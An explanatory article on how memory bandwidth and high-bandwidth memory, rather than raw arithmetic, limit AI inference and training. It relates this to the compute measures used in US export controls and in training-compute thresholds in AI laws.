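# Memory bandwidth and high-bandwidth memory as limits on AI, beside raw compute

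## Operations, memory and the measures used to limit AI hardware

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a computer chip moves data between its memory and its processor. Makers of artificial-intelligence chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to raise that rate. Both matter for AI policy because governments that limit AI hardware have mostly measured arithmetic instead. Export rules score a chip by how many additions and multiplications it can perform each second, and laws on AI developers take effect when the arithmetic used to train one model passes a fixed total. But in much AI work, especially generating text with a finished model, data reaches the processor more slowly than the processor could use it, so a chip with faster arithmetic and the same memory would finish no sooner.

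### Operations and bytes

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or one multiplication of numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP measures an amount of work and FLOP/s measures a rate. Both appear in policy, so the "/s" matters. AI chips run at hundreds of trillions of FLOP/s or more, and the exact figure depends on how many bits each number takes up. A chip can usually handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers (two bytes each), but with less precision.

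Memory also has two measures. Capacity is how many bytes it can hold, and bandwidth is how many bytes per second can pass between it and the processor. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets during training. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, put the weights of the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 at 140 GB, or two bytes each. The H100, a data-centre chip that NVIDIA released in 2022, has a capacity of 80 GB, so the model needs at least two of them to run. Bandwidth determines how long the processor takes to read the weights from memory. NVIDIA lists 3.35 terabytes (trillion bytes) per second for the H100, enough to read its whole memory in about 24 milliseconds.

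Most of that memory sits outside the processor. The processor's own memory, called SRAM, is very fast but takes up a lot of silicon, and the H100's largest on-chip store holds 50 MB. Its main memory is 80 GB of DRAM, a denser type, which is 1,600 times as much. A few firms have tried to do without DRAM. Groq, a chip company, built a processor with roughly 230 MB of SRAM and about 80 terabytes per second of bandwidth, more than twenty times the H100's, but according to Patel and Singh, serving one 70-billion-weight model takes about 576 of these chips. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, report that Groq and Cerebras, another company that relied on SRAM, both had to add external DRAM later. Large models have outgrown what fits on a processor, so the speed of the connection to DRAM matters a great deal.

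### How an HBM stack is built

Computer makers normally plug DRAM into a circuit board as separate modules, some centimetres from the processor, and a standard module exchanges data over 64 lines at once. HBM makers instead stack DRAM dies (single cut pieces of silicon), up to sixteen in the newest generations. Vertical connections called through-silicon vias run down through the stack to a base die, which handles the traffic in and out. A packaging plant then mounts several stacks right beside the processor, typically on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon with much finer wiring than a circuit board. The short distance and fine wiring allow 1,024 data connections, or pins, per stack, and 2,048 in HBM4, the generation of 2026.

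Nearly all of HBM's advantage comes from this width. Ma and Patterson, both at Google, compared an HBM4 stack with a module of ordinary DDR5 server memory running at the same speed per pin. The stack has thirty-two times as many lines and thirty-two times the bandwidth, 1,638 GB per second against 51. Its capacity is smaller, at 48 GB against 64 GB.

The table gives their figures for the six generations so far. Each figure is the maximum its generation allows. Capacities are in gibibytes, which are about 7% larger than gigabytes.

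| Generation | Year | Dies per stack | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | Capacity per stack (GiB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 4 | 128 | 4 |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 8 | 307 | 8 |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 12 | 461 | 24 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 12 | 819 | 24 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 16 | 1,254 | 48 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 16 | 2,048 | 64 |

Real products can fall short of these limits. The H100 has five HBM3 stacks, according to NVIDIA, and its total bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second works out to 670 GB per second per stack, compared with the 819 GB per second that HBM3 permits. Adding stacks also increases bandwidth, but the memory connections leave a processor along its edge, which has limited room. NVIDIA's V100 has four stacks and the H100 has five. The next generation, Blackwell, has eight stacks and joins two processor dies in one package.

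### The roofline rule

Whether arithmetic or memory holds a job back depends on the job as well as the chip. Engineers describe the job by its arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs for each byte it reads from or writes to memory. The roofline rule then puts a ceiling on its speed:

attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

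A model's weights are stored in matrices, which are large grids of numbers. Suppose the processor multiplies a matrix by a single column of numbers. It reads each two-byte entry, multiplies it by one number and adds the result to a running sum. That makes two operations for two bytes, an intensity of 1. At that intensity, memory bandwidth limits an H100 to 3.35 trillion FLOP/s, about a third of one per cent of the chip's peak. If the processor multiplies the same matrix by 500 columns together, it reads each entry once and uses it 500 times. The intensity rises to a little below 500, since the columns also take up some memory traffic, and the arithmetic units become the limit.

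The crossover is the chip's ridge point, its peak FLOP/s divided by its memory bandwidth. NVIDIA advertises a peak of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for the H100 on 16-bit numbers, but according to a footnote in its datasheet, this assumes sparsity, a feature that skips part of the work when many of the weights are zero. Without sparsity, the peak is half as high, about 989 trillion FLOP/s. Dividing that by the H100's bandwidth of 3.35 trillion bytes per second gives a ridge point of about 295 operations per byte. The H100 needs 24 milliseconds to read its full 80 GB of memory, and in that time its arithmetic units could perform nearly 24 trillion operations. A job that performs fewer operations on that data leaves some of the units idle.

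Published figures for "the H100" differ because more than one product is sold under that name. *XQUANT* (Tomar, Hooper and colleagues, 2025), a paper on shrinking the memory needs of language models, uses 378 FLOPs per byte, which is correct for the slower plug-in card, with 756 trillion FLOP/s and 2 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth.

Training a model and reading a long prompt (prefill) tend to lie above the ridge point, while writing the answer one word-fragment at a time (decode) lies far below it. The roofline is only an upper limit on performance. Patel and Singh report that a well-tuned matrix multiplication reaches 80 to 90% of the H100's peak, while FlashAttention-2, a carefully optimised routine for one central step of a language model, reaches about 35%. In independent benchmarks, AMD's MI300X reached about 620 trillion FLOP/s of the 1,307 trillion on its specification sheet,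 a shortfall that Patel and Singh attribute largely to immature software.

### Why arithmetic pulled ahead of memory

Ma and Patterson found that the peak speed of NVIDIA's processors on 64-bit numbers rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. The operations available per byte therefore grew nearly fivefold, and the causes of that growth persist.

Memory bandwidth lags behind compute partly because arithmetic units spread over the whole area of a chip, and each new manufacturing process packs more of them in, while the memory connections have to share the edge. DRAM has also become harder to improve. Dies of 8 gigabits appeared in 2014, and Ma and Patterson expect quadrupling that capacity to take more than ten years, compared with three to six for earlier fourfold gains. Between 2023 and 2025, the price of HBM per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth rose by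 about 35%, because taller stacks are harder to make and package. Ordinary DDR4 memory meanwhile fell to roughly half its 2022 price on both measures. All memory prices jumped in 2026 on unexpected demand, though Ma and Patterson think HBM and DDR4 prices will still diverge in the long run. Memory access also uses more energy than computation. Patel and Singh cite an estimate, for an older manufacturing process, that fetching 64 bits from DRAM takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, against a few picojoules for an operation on the chip itself.

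Ma and Patterson expect the gap to keep widening, but recent chips only partly support this, at least at a fixed precision. At 16-bit precision, the specifications that Patel and Singh collect imply 156 operations per byte for NVIDIA's A100 of 2020, 295 for the H100, and 281 for the B200, a Blackwell chip. The ratio nearly doubled in one generation, then fell slightly because the B200's memory bandwidth grew slightly faster than its arithmetic. Google's ratio rose later, from about 166 for the TPU v5p to about 313 for Ironwood, released in late 2025. A ratio near 300 is still a very poor match for a job that performs one operation per byte.

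### What the rules count

US export controls measure arithmetic through a score called total processing performance, or TPP. The agency that writes the controls is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. In October 2023 it threw out an earlier test with four sub-parts and put two simpler paragraphs in its place, as the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) records. The formula appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

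TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

with the total taken over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate computations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate takes two numbers, multiplies them and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and the 2 is there because the industry counts this as two operations. Twice the MacTOPS is therefore the FLOP/s figure on a datasheet. The bit length corrects for precision. The H100 performs 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, and 989 × 16 is about 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it performs 1,979 trillion, and 1,979 × 8 comes to the same score.

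A data-centre chip falls under the stricter paragraph of the export entry if its TPP is 4,800 or more, and the H100's is more than three times that. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also falls under it if its performance density, the TPP divided by the chip's area, is at least 5.92. The density test stops makers from avoiding the limit by selling small, fast chips that buyers then combine. A second paragraph covers chips with somewhat lower scores, and a third covers HBM itself, with a separate threshold that BIS added in December 2024.

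Laws on AI developers use total operations instead of a rate. A training-run FLOP cap sets a threshold for the number of operations used to train one model, though the caps now in force trigger duties rather than prohibit training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and includes later fine-tuning in the total. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 also tied federal reporting duties to training compute, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

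Running at full peak, 10,000 H100s would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about twelve days, though in practice they would need a good deal longer. Patel and Singh estimate 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the 70-billion-weight Llama 3, just under the European threshold. Ansari objects to such thresholds because developers report their own totals and no jurisdiction has an independent technical means of checking them. Ansari also objects that the thresholds stay fixed while the compute behind frontier models has doubled roughly every six months. At that pace, compute would grow from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP in less than two years.

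Neither measure accounts for memory. NVIDIA's H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, and so the same TPP, but it has 141 GB of memory instead of 80 and a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second instead of 3.35. By the roofline rule, a job well below the ridge point can run up to 43% faster on it. Training-run totals also leave out the work a model does after training, including the text generation for which bandwidth matters most. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* opened case-by-case review to certain exports to China, on condition that a chip stay below both a TPP limit and a limit on total DRAM bandwidth, the combined rate between a chip and all its DRAM. How much a rule that counts only operations misses, and whether a limit on memory would cover it, depends on what memory does in particular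 cases, such as when a model answers its users.

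## Generating text: why memory bandwidth sets the speed

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It answers a request in two phases. In prefill it processes the whole prompt at once, and in decode it writes the answer one token at a time. Both phases use the same weights and much the same matrix multiplications, but they differ in how many times the chip can use each weight before reading it from memory again.

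### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

A model passes each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention brings in information from earlier in the text. The layer computes a key and a value, both lists of numbers, for every token, and a query for the current token. It compares the query with all the earlier keys, then adds up the earlier values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best. Several units called heads do this in parallel. A feed-forward step then multiplies the result by additional large weight matrices.

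The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the answer grows, so servers keep them in memory instead of recomputing them. This store is the KV cache. Patel and Singh give its size for one conversation, at two bytes per number:

KV cache bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × 2

The first 2 accounts for the cache holding both keys and values, and the last 2 is the number of bytes used to store each number. Every token adds the same amount to the cache, whether it comes from the prompt or the answer.

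During prefill, the chip has the whole prompt, so it can multiply each weight matrix by thousands of columns at once. During decode, it has only one column per conversation, because the model has to finish one token before it can start the next. For every new token, the chip reads all the weights and that conversation's whole KV cache from off-chip memory, because its on-chip memory is far too small to hold them between tokens.

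### One model on one chip

*FlashAccel* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba with about 32 billion weights, on an H100 with 80 GB of memory. At two bytes each, the weights take up about 64 GB, which leaves 16 GB for KV caches. A conversation of 8,000 tokens needs about 2 GB of cache, consistent with the formula above for 64 layers with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each.

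Suppose one user sends an 8,000-token prompt. Each token needs about 64 billion operations, two for each weight, so prefill takes 512 trillion operations, or roughly half a second at the H100's peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s. Reading the weights once takes 19 milliseconds. In practice the chip rereads some data and runs below its peak, but the arithmetic takes so much longer than the reading that it still limits prefill speed.

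During decode, generating each token requires reading 64 GB of weights and 2 GB of cache from memory. At 3.35 terabytes per second, that takes just under 20 milliseconds, 19 of them for the weights. The 64 billion operations take about 0.07 milliseconds, and attention over the cache adds roughly a quarter to the arithmetic, which still takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. The arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time, and the user gets at most about 51 tokens per second.

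Measurements on a very similar model agree fairly well with this. In *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran the earlier Qwen2.5-32B on an A100, whose memory bandwidth is about 2 terabytes per second. Prefill of a 4,096-token prompt took 1.24 seconds, or 0.3 milliseconds per token. In a chat test with short prompts, generating each token took 45 milliseconds, about 150 times as long. Reading 64 GB of weights at the A100's full bandwidth would take 31 milliseconds, so the system ran at about 70% of the speed memory allows.

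### Batching and its ceiling

Operators normally batch several conversations on each chip, so that each pass over the weights produces one token for every conversation in the batch. The chip reads the weights once per step regardless of batch size, but each conversation needs its own KV cache.

In the Qwen3-32B example, 16 GB of free memory holds eight caches of 2 GB. Each step reads the full 80 GB, takes about 24 milliseconds and produces eight tokens, or about 335 tokens per second across all users. Each user gets 42 tokens per second, not much less than the 51 a single user would get. Even with eight users, the chip uses only about 2% of its arithmetic capacity.

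The H100 can hold a batch of at most eight for the full model, but in practice Wang, Xue and colleagues could run only smaller ones because the software also needs some memory. To test larger batches, they cut the model to 8 layers. Throughput rose a good deal with batch size, and each step took only slightly longer.

The table extends the calculation to batches too large for the H100's memory, assuming a chip with the same speed and more memory. The last column counts only the arithmetic done on the weights.

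| Conversations at once | Memory needed (GB) | Time per step (ms) | Tokens/s per user | Tokens/s in total | Share of peak arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 20 | 51 | 51 | 0.3% |
| 8 | 80 | 24 | 42 | 335 | 2% |
| 32 | 128 | 38 | 26 | 840 | 5% |
| 128 | 320 | 96 | 10 | 1,340 | 9% |
| No limit | no limit | no limit | near 0 | 1,675 | 11% |

Total throughput levels off because the cache reads grow with the batch. In a very large batch, each token's share of the weight reads becomes negligible, but each token still requires reading its own 2 GB of cache. The 64 billion operations on the weights then come to about 32 operations per byte, or about 40 with the attention arithmetic included, while the H100's ridge point is about 295. At this context length, no batch is large enough to make arithmetic the limit. By allowing larger batches, more memory capacity would raise total output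 at most fivefold over the batch of eight, and each user would wait longer for every token.

A short identity makes it possible to read the share of idle arithmetic off a chip's specifications. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) gives it as:

(share of peak arithmetic in use) ÷ (share of memory bandwidth in use) = (arithmetic intensity of the job) ÷ (ridge point of the chip)

The case study used a batch of 64 on the H20, a chip that NVIDIA designed for sale to China under the export rules. Decode performed about 11 operations per byte, below the chip's ridge point of 74. When the job used 80% of the memory bandwidth, it could use only 12% of the arithmetic capacity. That 12% results from the job and the chip, not from a software fault.

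### What researchers have measured

Memory bandwidth can still limit inference at large batch sizes, although operators have often assumed that arithmetic becomes the limit. *Mind the Memory Gap* (2025) found that GPU throughput levelled off because DRAM bandwidth had run out, while much of the arithmetic capacity was idle. *SLIM* (2026) reports similar behaviour for Mistral-7B, a small open model. During decode with long conversations, the chip used close to 80% of its memory read bandwidth on average, with frequent peaks near 100%. Some runs with larger batches failed because the KV caches no longer fitted in memory.

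The size of the gap between prefill and decode depends on the set-up. In *FengHuang*, a Microsoft Research report, Li, Qu and colleagues (2025) calculated that Qwen3 needs roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation in decode as in prefill. Wang, Xiao and colleagues measured a smaller gap on the A100 with chat prompts, where the arithmetic intensity of the feed-forward step fell from about 95 operations per byte in prefill to about 8 in decode. Even 95 is below the A100's ridge point of 156, so by the roofline rule short chat prompts may not bring prefill to the arithmetic limit. Still, they found that full arithmetic pipelines caused about 37% of the processor's waiting in prefill but only 3 or 4% in decode, where waiting for memory became the largest cause.

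A bigger on-chip memory would not help decode much. *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026) describes an experiment that cut a GPU's second-level cache, its largest on-chip memory, to a sixteenth of its size. Prefill then read from DRAM up to four times as often, because it had been reusing data from the cache. The number of DRAM reads during decode hardly changed, because decode had been reusing almost nothing.

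The evidence is weaker for small models that serve one user at a time, as a robot or in-car assistant would. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed three models with 7 to 8 billion weights on four NVIDIA chips. On the L4, a small chip whose memory bandwidth is 300 GB per second, Qwen-2.5-7B reached 81% of the speed that bandwidth would allow. On the H100, with eleven times the bandwidth, it reached only 27%. Chen attributes the shortfall to the time the host computer takes to launch each small piece of work, which is about the same on any chip and so takes up a larger share of the total time on a fast one.

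To test this, Chen recorded the sequence of launches once and replayed it, which removes most of the launch overhead. This made the H100 1.26 times as fast as before and the L4 only 1.03 times. The result supports the explanation but accounts for only part of the gap, because the H100 still needed 11.8 milliseconds per token, more than twice the memory floor of under 5. Launch overhead should matter less for larger models, because each step takes longer. Consistent with this, Wang, Xiao and colleagues' figures imply 70% for a 32-billion-weight model on an A100, compared with 31% for Chen's 7-billion-weight model on the same type of chip, although the two used different software.

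For the largest models, there are more calculated estimates than public measurements. In *Efficient LLM Inference*, a study from NVIDIA's research arm, Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) calculated upper limits for servers with up to 128 chips, assuming perfectly timed memory reads and no software overhead. At a batch of 32, they estimated that decode performs about 42 operations per byte for the 405-billion-weight Llama 3 and about 90 for the 671-billion-weight DeepSeek-V3. The hypothetical chip has a ridge point of about 560 operations per byte, and with small batches it used 1% or less of its arithmetic capacity. Doubling or quadrupling the memory bandwidth made answers much faster, but further increases helped less because the chips spent more time waiting to synchronise with each other.

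### Reading fewer bytes per token

Engineers have several ways to reduce the reading per token besides batching. They help in different ways, and the Qwen3-32B example shows how much.

Quantisation stores numbers in fewer bits. Patel and Singh describe methods that reduce weights to three or four bits each with little loss of accuracy. At four bits, Qwen3-32B's weights shrink from 64 GB to about 16 GB. Generating each token for a single user then requires reading 18 GB instead of 66 GB, so generation could run at about 185 tokens per second. The smaller weights also leave 64 GB of memory for caches, enough for 32 conversations.

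The gain depends on whether the software can use the compressed weights directly. Chen compared three four-bit methods on the L4, where 16-bit weights took 62 milliseconds per token. Two cut this only to 59 and 45 milliseconds. The third, which had code written for that generation of chip, cut it to 17 milliseconds, 3.6 times as fast and close to the fourfold saving in bytes.

Engineers can quantise the KV cache too. At four bits it shrinks to 27% of its original size, according to Tomar and colleagues. On LongBench, a set of tests on long documents, an 8-billion-weight Llama model scored 48.4 with a four-bit cache and 48.5 with the full cache. At two bits the score fell to 39.9. Tomar and colleagues' own method stores a compressed copy of each layer's input and recomputes the keys and values from it for every token, which uses idle arithmetic capacity to save memory. At two bits it scored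 44.6, still clearly below the full cache.

The next table shows how these two kinds of compression would affect the Qwen3-32B example if the operator fills the H100's 80 GB each time. Reading the full memory always takes about 24 milliseconds, so each user gets 42 tokens per second in every row, and only the number of users sharing the chip changes.

| Weights | KV cache | Conversations that fit | Tokens/s in total | Share of peak arithmetic |
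|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16-bit | 8 | 335 | 2% |
| 16-bit | 4-bit | 29 | 1,200 | 8% |
| 4-bit | 16-bit | 32 | 1,340 | 9% |
| 4-bit | 4-bit | 118 | 4,900 | 32% |

These figures are upper limits that assume the chip takes no time to unpack the compressed numbers. Still, compression can raise one chip's output more than tenfold without changing its FLOP/s or memory.

Model designers have also built models that need a smaller cache. In older models such as GPT-3, every attention head has its own keys and values, and Patel and Singh calculate that GPT-3 needs a 19.3 GB cache for only 4,000 tokens. Most recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. In Qwen3-32B, eight heads share each set. Without sharing, one 8,000-token conversation would need about 17 GB of cache, more than the H100 has left after the weights. DeepSeek's models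 use latent attention, which compresses keys and values together into one shorter list. Li and colleagues say this makes the cache up to ten times smaller than in the older design, but grouped-query attention already achieves much of that reduction.

Sparse attention reads only part of the cache for each token. Tomar and colleagues describe one such method, Loki, which uses shortened keys to find the most important ones and then loads only those in full. The server still stores the whole cache, so this saves bandwidth but not capacity. If Qwen3-32B read a quarter of each cache, a step for eight users would read 68 GB instead of 80 GB, and throughput would rise by only about 18%. Sparse attention is worthwhile when conversations are so long that the caches are larger than the model.

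Speculative decoding lets a model produce several tokens in one pass, instead of finishing each token before starting the next. A much smaller model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, as it would process a short prompt. It keeps the guesses that come before the first one it rejects. Batching shares only the weight reads among users, but checking several guesses from one conversation together shares the cache reads as well. Suppose the small model takes 1 GB and guesses four tokens at a time, and each pass of the large model yields three good tokens. One user's reads would fall from 66 GB per token to about 23 GB, and decoding would run nearly three times as fast. The chip does more arithmetic, because it also processes guesses that it then discards. The savings depend on how often the small model guesses right.

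### Separate servers for the two phases

Many operators now run prefill and decode on different machines and send the KV cache from the prefill machines to the decode machines. This keeps long prompts from delaying other people's answers and lets operators choose batch sizes, and in principle chips, separately for each phase. Decode still has to read as many bytes as before. If both groups of servers use the same kind of chip, decode servers leave most of their arithmetic capacity idle and prefill servers leave most of their memory bandwidth idle, according to *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM*.

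Wang, Xue and colleagues cite figures from one day of DeepSeek's service, when its prefill servers took in 608 billion tokens and its decode servers wrote 168 billion. Decode needed more GPUs despite handling fewer tokens, about 1,051 against 764 for prefill. Davies and colleagues report ten decode nodes for every prefill node at the same company, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but decode takes the larger share in both accounts.

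DeepSeek also saved prefill work by storing the keys and values from earlier turns of a conversation and reusing them when the user sent a follow-up message. Of the 608 billion input tokens, 342 billion came from these stored caches. But the caches take up memory, and Wang, Xue and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a server may need up to four times as much cache memory to get the full benefit.

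### When arithmetic becomes the limit

Decode can reach the arithmetic limit if the caches are small and the batch is large. With 500-token conversations instead of 8,000-token ones, Qwen3-32B's cache takes about 0.13 GB per conversation, and 122 conversations fit on the H100 at full precision. The chip then uses about a third of its arithmetic capacity. If the operator also compresses weights and caches to four bits, the job crosses the ridge point at about 90 conversations, and more memory bandwidth would not help beyond that. At 8,000 tokens the same compression is not enough, as the 32% in the table above shows.

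Davies and colleagues found a similar boundary in their model. With large batches and short contexts, DeepSeek-V3 became limited by compute on all three DRAM-based designs they studied, though the effect weakened as the context grew.

In some uses, a model spends most of its time in prefill. Wang, Xiao and colleagues had a 7-billion-weight model write 128 tokens in response to prompts of increasing length. Once the prompt exceeded about 2,000 tokens, prefill took longer than decode. A service that reads long documents and returns short summaries therefore needs fast arithmetic. According to Ma and Patterson, diffusion models, which produce all their tokens at once and then refine them over several rounds, also need more compute but not more memory.

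### Mixture-of-experts models and long answers

Two recent changes in how developers build and use models put more pressure on memory. One is the mixture-of-experts design, which splits the feed-forward step into many blocks of weights, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in a layer and leaves up to 95% of its weights unused for any one token. This reduces both the arithmetic and the amount of data read from memory per token.

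A mixture-of-experts design does not reduce the memory the model needs, because the next token may use any of the experts. Li and colleagues found that the arithmetic needed per token, relative to the model's size in memory, fell about tenfold from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3. Over a similar period, the FLOP/s per gigabyte of memory in NVIDIA's chips rose about 34-fold from the V100 to the GB200. The team was proposing a new memory system for AI servers, so it had reason to stress this gap, but the trend is visible in published specifications.

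Mixture-of-experts models also make batching less effective. Two users share a weight read only if their tokens go to the same expert, so an operator needs a much larger batch to spread the reads across users. These models do fewer operations per token, but their cache reads do not shrink. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion weights but uses only 3.3 billion of them per token, which takes 6.6 billion operations. By the KV cache formula, an 8,000-token conversation takes about 0.8 GB. With an unlimited batch, that comes to about 8 operations on the weights per byte read, a quarter of the figure for Qwen3-32B. DeepSeek-V3 gets more operations per byte in Davies and colleagues' calculations, largely because its latent attention makes the cache so small.

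The other change is longer answers. Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate steps before the final reply, all of it generated during decode. *TileLens* (Ju, Chung and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason decode now accounts for most of a request's time. In the Qwen3-32B example, prefill of the 8,000-token prompt takes half a second or a little more. At 42 tokens per second, a 500-token reply then takes about 12 seconds, and a 20,000-token chain of reasoning about eight minutes.

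Longer answers also make each later token take more work to generate, because they go into the cache. By the end of that chain the conversation is 28,000 tokens long and its cache takes more than 7 GB, so only two such conversations fit on the chip. Total output drops from 335 tokens per second to about 85. The problem is greater with larger models. Davies and colleagues calculate that one user with 64,000 tokens of context on the 405-billion-weight Llama 3 needs nearly 16 GB of cache, and that a server for 32 such users needs at least 881 GB of memory, which takes eleven H100s for capacity alone.

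Energy use also rises with the length of the answer. Wang, Xiao and colleagues kept the answer at 256 tokens and increased the prompt from 16 to 2,048 tokens, and the energy per request stayed at about 440 joules. When they kept the prompt short and lengthened the answer, each extra token used about 1.7 joules. Developers also have models write many long answers during reinforcement learning, so part of this decode work now happens during training.

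## Training a large model: where memory limits the run

The memory bandwidth that limits decode may also limit training. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, a memo from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the January 2026 BIS rule's limits on TPP and total DRAM bandwidth as proxies for a chip's ability to train advanced AI. According to IAPS, more bandwidth lets developers train larger models, use their chips more efficiently and build memory-intensive designs such as mixture-of-experts models.

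Whether that is right depends on the phase of training. Developers first pre-train a model on a very large body of text, which uses most of the operations in a conventional run. They then post-train it, increasingly by reinforcement learning, and this puts a very different load on the chip.

### The memory wall

Computer scientists worried about memory long before language models. John Ousterhout warned in 1990 that memory bandwidth was not keeping up with processor speed, and in 1995 William Wulf and Sally McKee named the problem the memory wall. They described a processor that finds 80% of its data in fast on-chip memory and fetches the other 20% from DRAM. If those fetches take more than five processor cycles, DRAM alone sets the speed, and a faster processor doesn't help.

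*AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) updates the memory-wall argument for AI hardware. Every two years over a twenty-year period, the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware tripled, while DRAM bandwidth grew 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips grew 1.4-fold. Over the full twenty years, arithmetic speed grew about 60,000-fold, DRAM bandwidth about 100-fold and link bandwidth about 30-fold.

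"AI and Memory Wall" concludes that memory has become the main bottleneck in AI, "particularly in serving", and its supporting measurements are all of inference. They cover three older language models running on an Intel server processor, one request at a time. GPT-2, which writes token by token, took much longer than BERT-Base, a model of similar size that processes a whole text at once, although the two needed a similar number of operations. Pre-training resembles BERT in this respect, because the text already exists and the chip can work on all its tokens together. The paper therefore gives less support to a memory limit on pre-training than its title suggests, though the slow growth of links between chips matters a great deal in pre-training.

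### Why pre-training does many operations per byte

Suppose a chip multiplies a weight matrix of D by F numbers by a batch of B tokens, each of them a list of D numbers. It performs 2 × B × D × F operations. At two bytes per number, it reads 2 × D × F bytes of weights and 2 × B × D bytes of input, and it writes 2 × B × F bytes of output. Dividing the operations by the bytes gives:

arithmetic intensity = 1 ÷ (1/B + 1/D + 1/F)

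When a batch of B tokens is much smaller than the matrix, the multiplication does about B operations per byte moved. In pre-training, a single 4,096-token document gives a B of 4,096. The feed-forward matrices in the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 measure 8,192 by 28,672, which is not large enough for that approximation to hold, so the intensity is about 2,500 operations per byte. That is still more than eight times the H100's ridge point of 295.

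That figure is an upper bound because it assumes on-chip memory can hold the matrices while the chip works on them. Real software multiplies them in blocks and rereads some data, but the margin is still wide. *Part 8 of How To Scale Your Model*, from an online textbook on Google's TPU chips, puts the crossover for large matrix multiplications at a batch of 240 tokens.

The rest of a training step is also mostly matrix multiplication. After the forward pass, in which the model predicts each next token, the software compares the predictions with the real text and works backwards through the layers to find each weight's gradient, which shows how the weight should change. For every weight matrix, this backward pass needs two more multiplications of about the same size, one to find the error to pass to the layer before and one to find the gradient. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, in *Estimating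 training compute of Deep Learning models*, put the ratio of backward to forward operations close to 2 to 1. The forward pass takes two operations per weight and the backward pass takes four, so training takes about six operations per weight per token. Patel and Singh's figure of 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Llama 3 is this formula applied to 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens.

### How much memory a training run needs

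Training needs much more memory capacity than inference because the chip has to store more than the weights. In a common arrangement, the software keeps a two-byte working copy of each weight, a two-byte gradient and a four-byte copy of the weight that is precise enough to record very small changes. It also keeps two four-byte running averages per weight for the optimiser, the routine that turns gradients into weight changes.

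| Stored for each weight | Bytes | Total for 70 billion weights (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Working copy | 2 | 140 |
| Gradient | 2 | 140 |
| Precise copy | 4 | 280 |
| Optimiser's running averages | 8 | 560 |
| All of these | 16 | 1,120 |

Two H100s are enough to run the model, but that 1.12 TB would fill 14 of them and leave no room for activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass. The software has to keep these because the gradient of a weight matrix depends on the matrix's input. Llama 3 passes 8,192 numbers per token through each of its 80 layers. Storing only the input to each layer takes about 1.3 MB per token, or nearly 11 GB for one document of 8,192 tokens, and the results inside the layers take several times more.

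Large runs use thousands of chips, so total memory capacity rarely decides whether a developer can train a model at all. Capacity does affect how many chips must share one copy of the model, and those chips have to exchange data at every step. An H100 reads its own memory at 3,350 GB per second, but a typical network adapter between servers carries only 50 GB per second. Adding chips shortens the arithmetic each one does more than it shortens the exchange, until the run becomes what *How to Scale Your Model* calls "communication bound". A shortage of memory can therefore slow training by making chips wait for the network.

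### Recomputation and the FLOP count

Developers who are short of memory can reduce how much they need by doing more computation. In activation recomputation, also called checkpointing, the software saves only some activations during the forward pass, such as the input to each layer, and discards the rest. When the backward pass reaches a layer, the software recomputes that layer's activations from the saved input, uses them, and discards them.

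If the software recomputes the activations for every layer, it runs the forward pass twice. Each token then takes eight operations per weight instead of six, a third more, with no gain in what the model learns. Recomputing only some of the activations adds less computation. Gholami and colleagues cite a method that cuts activation memory by up to five times with 20% more computation.

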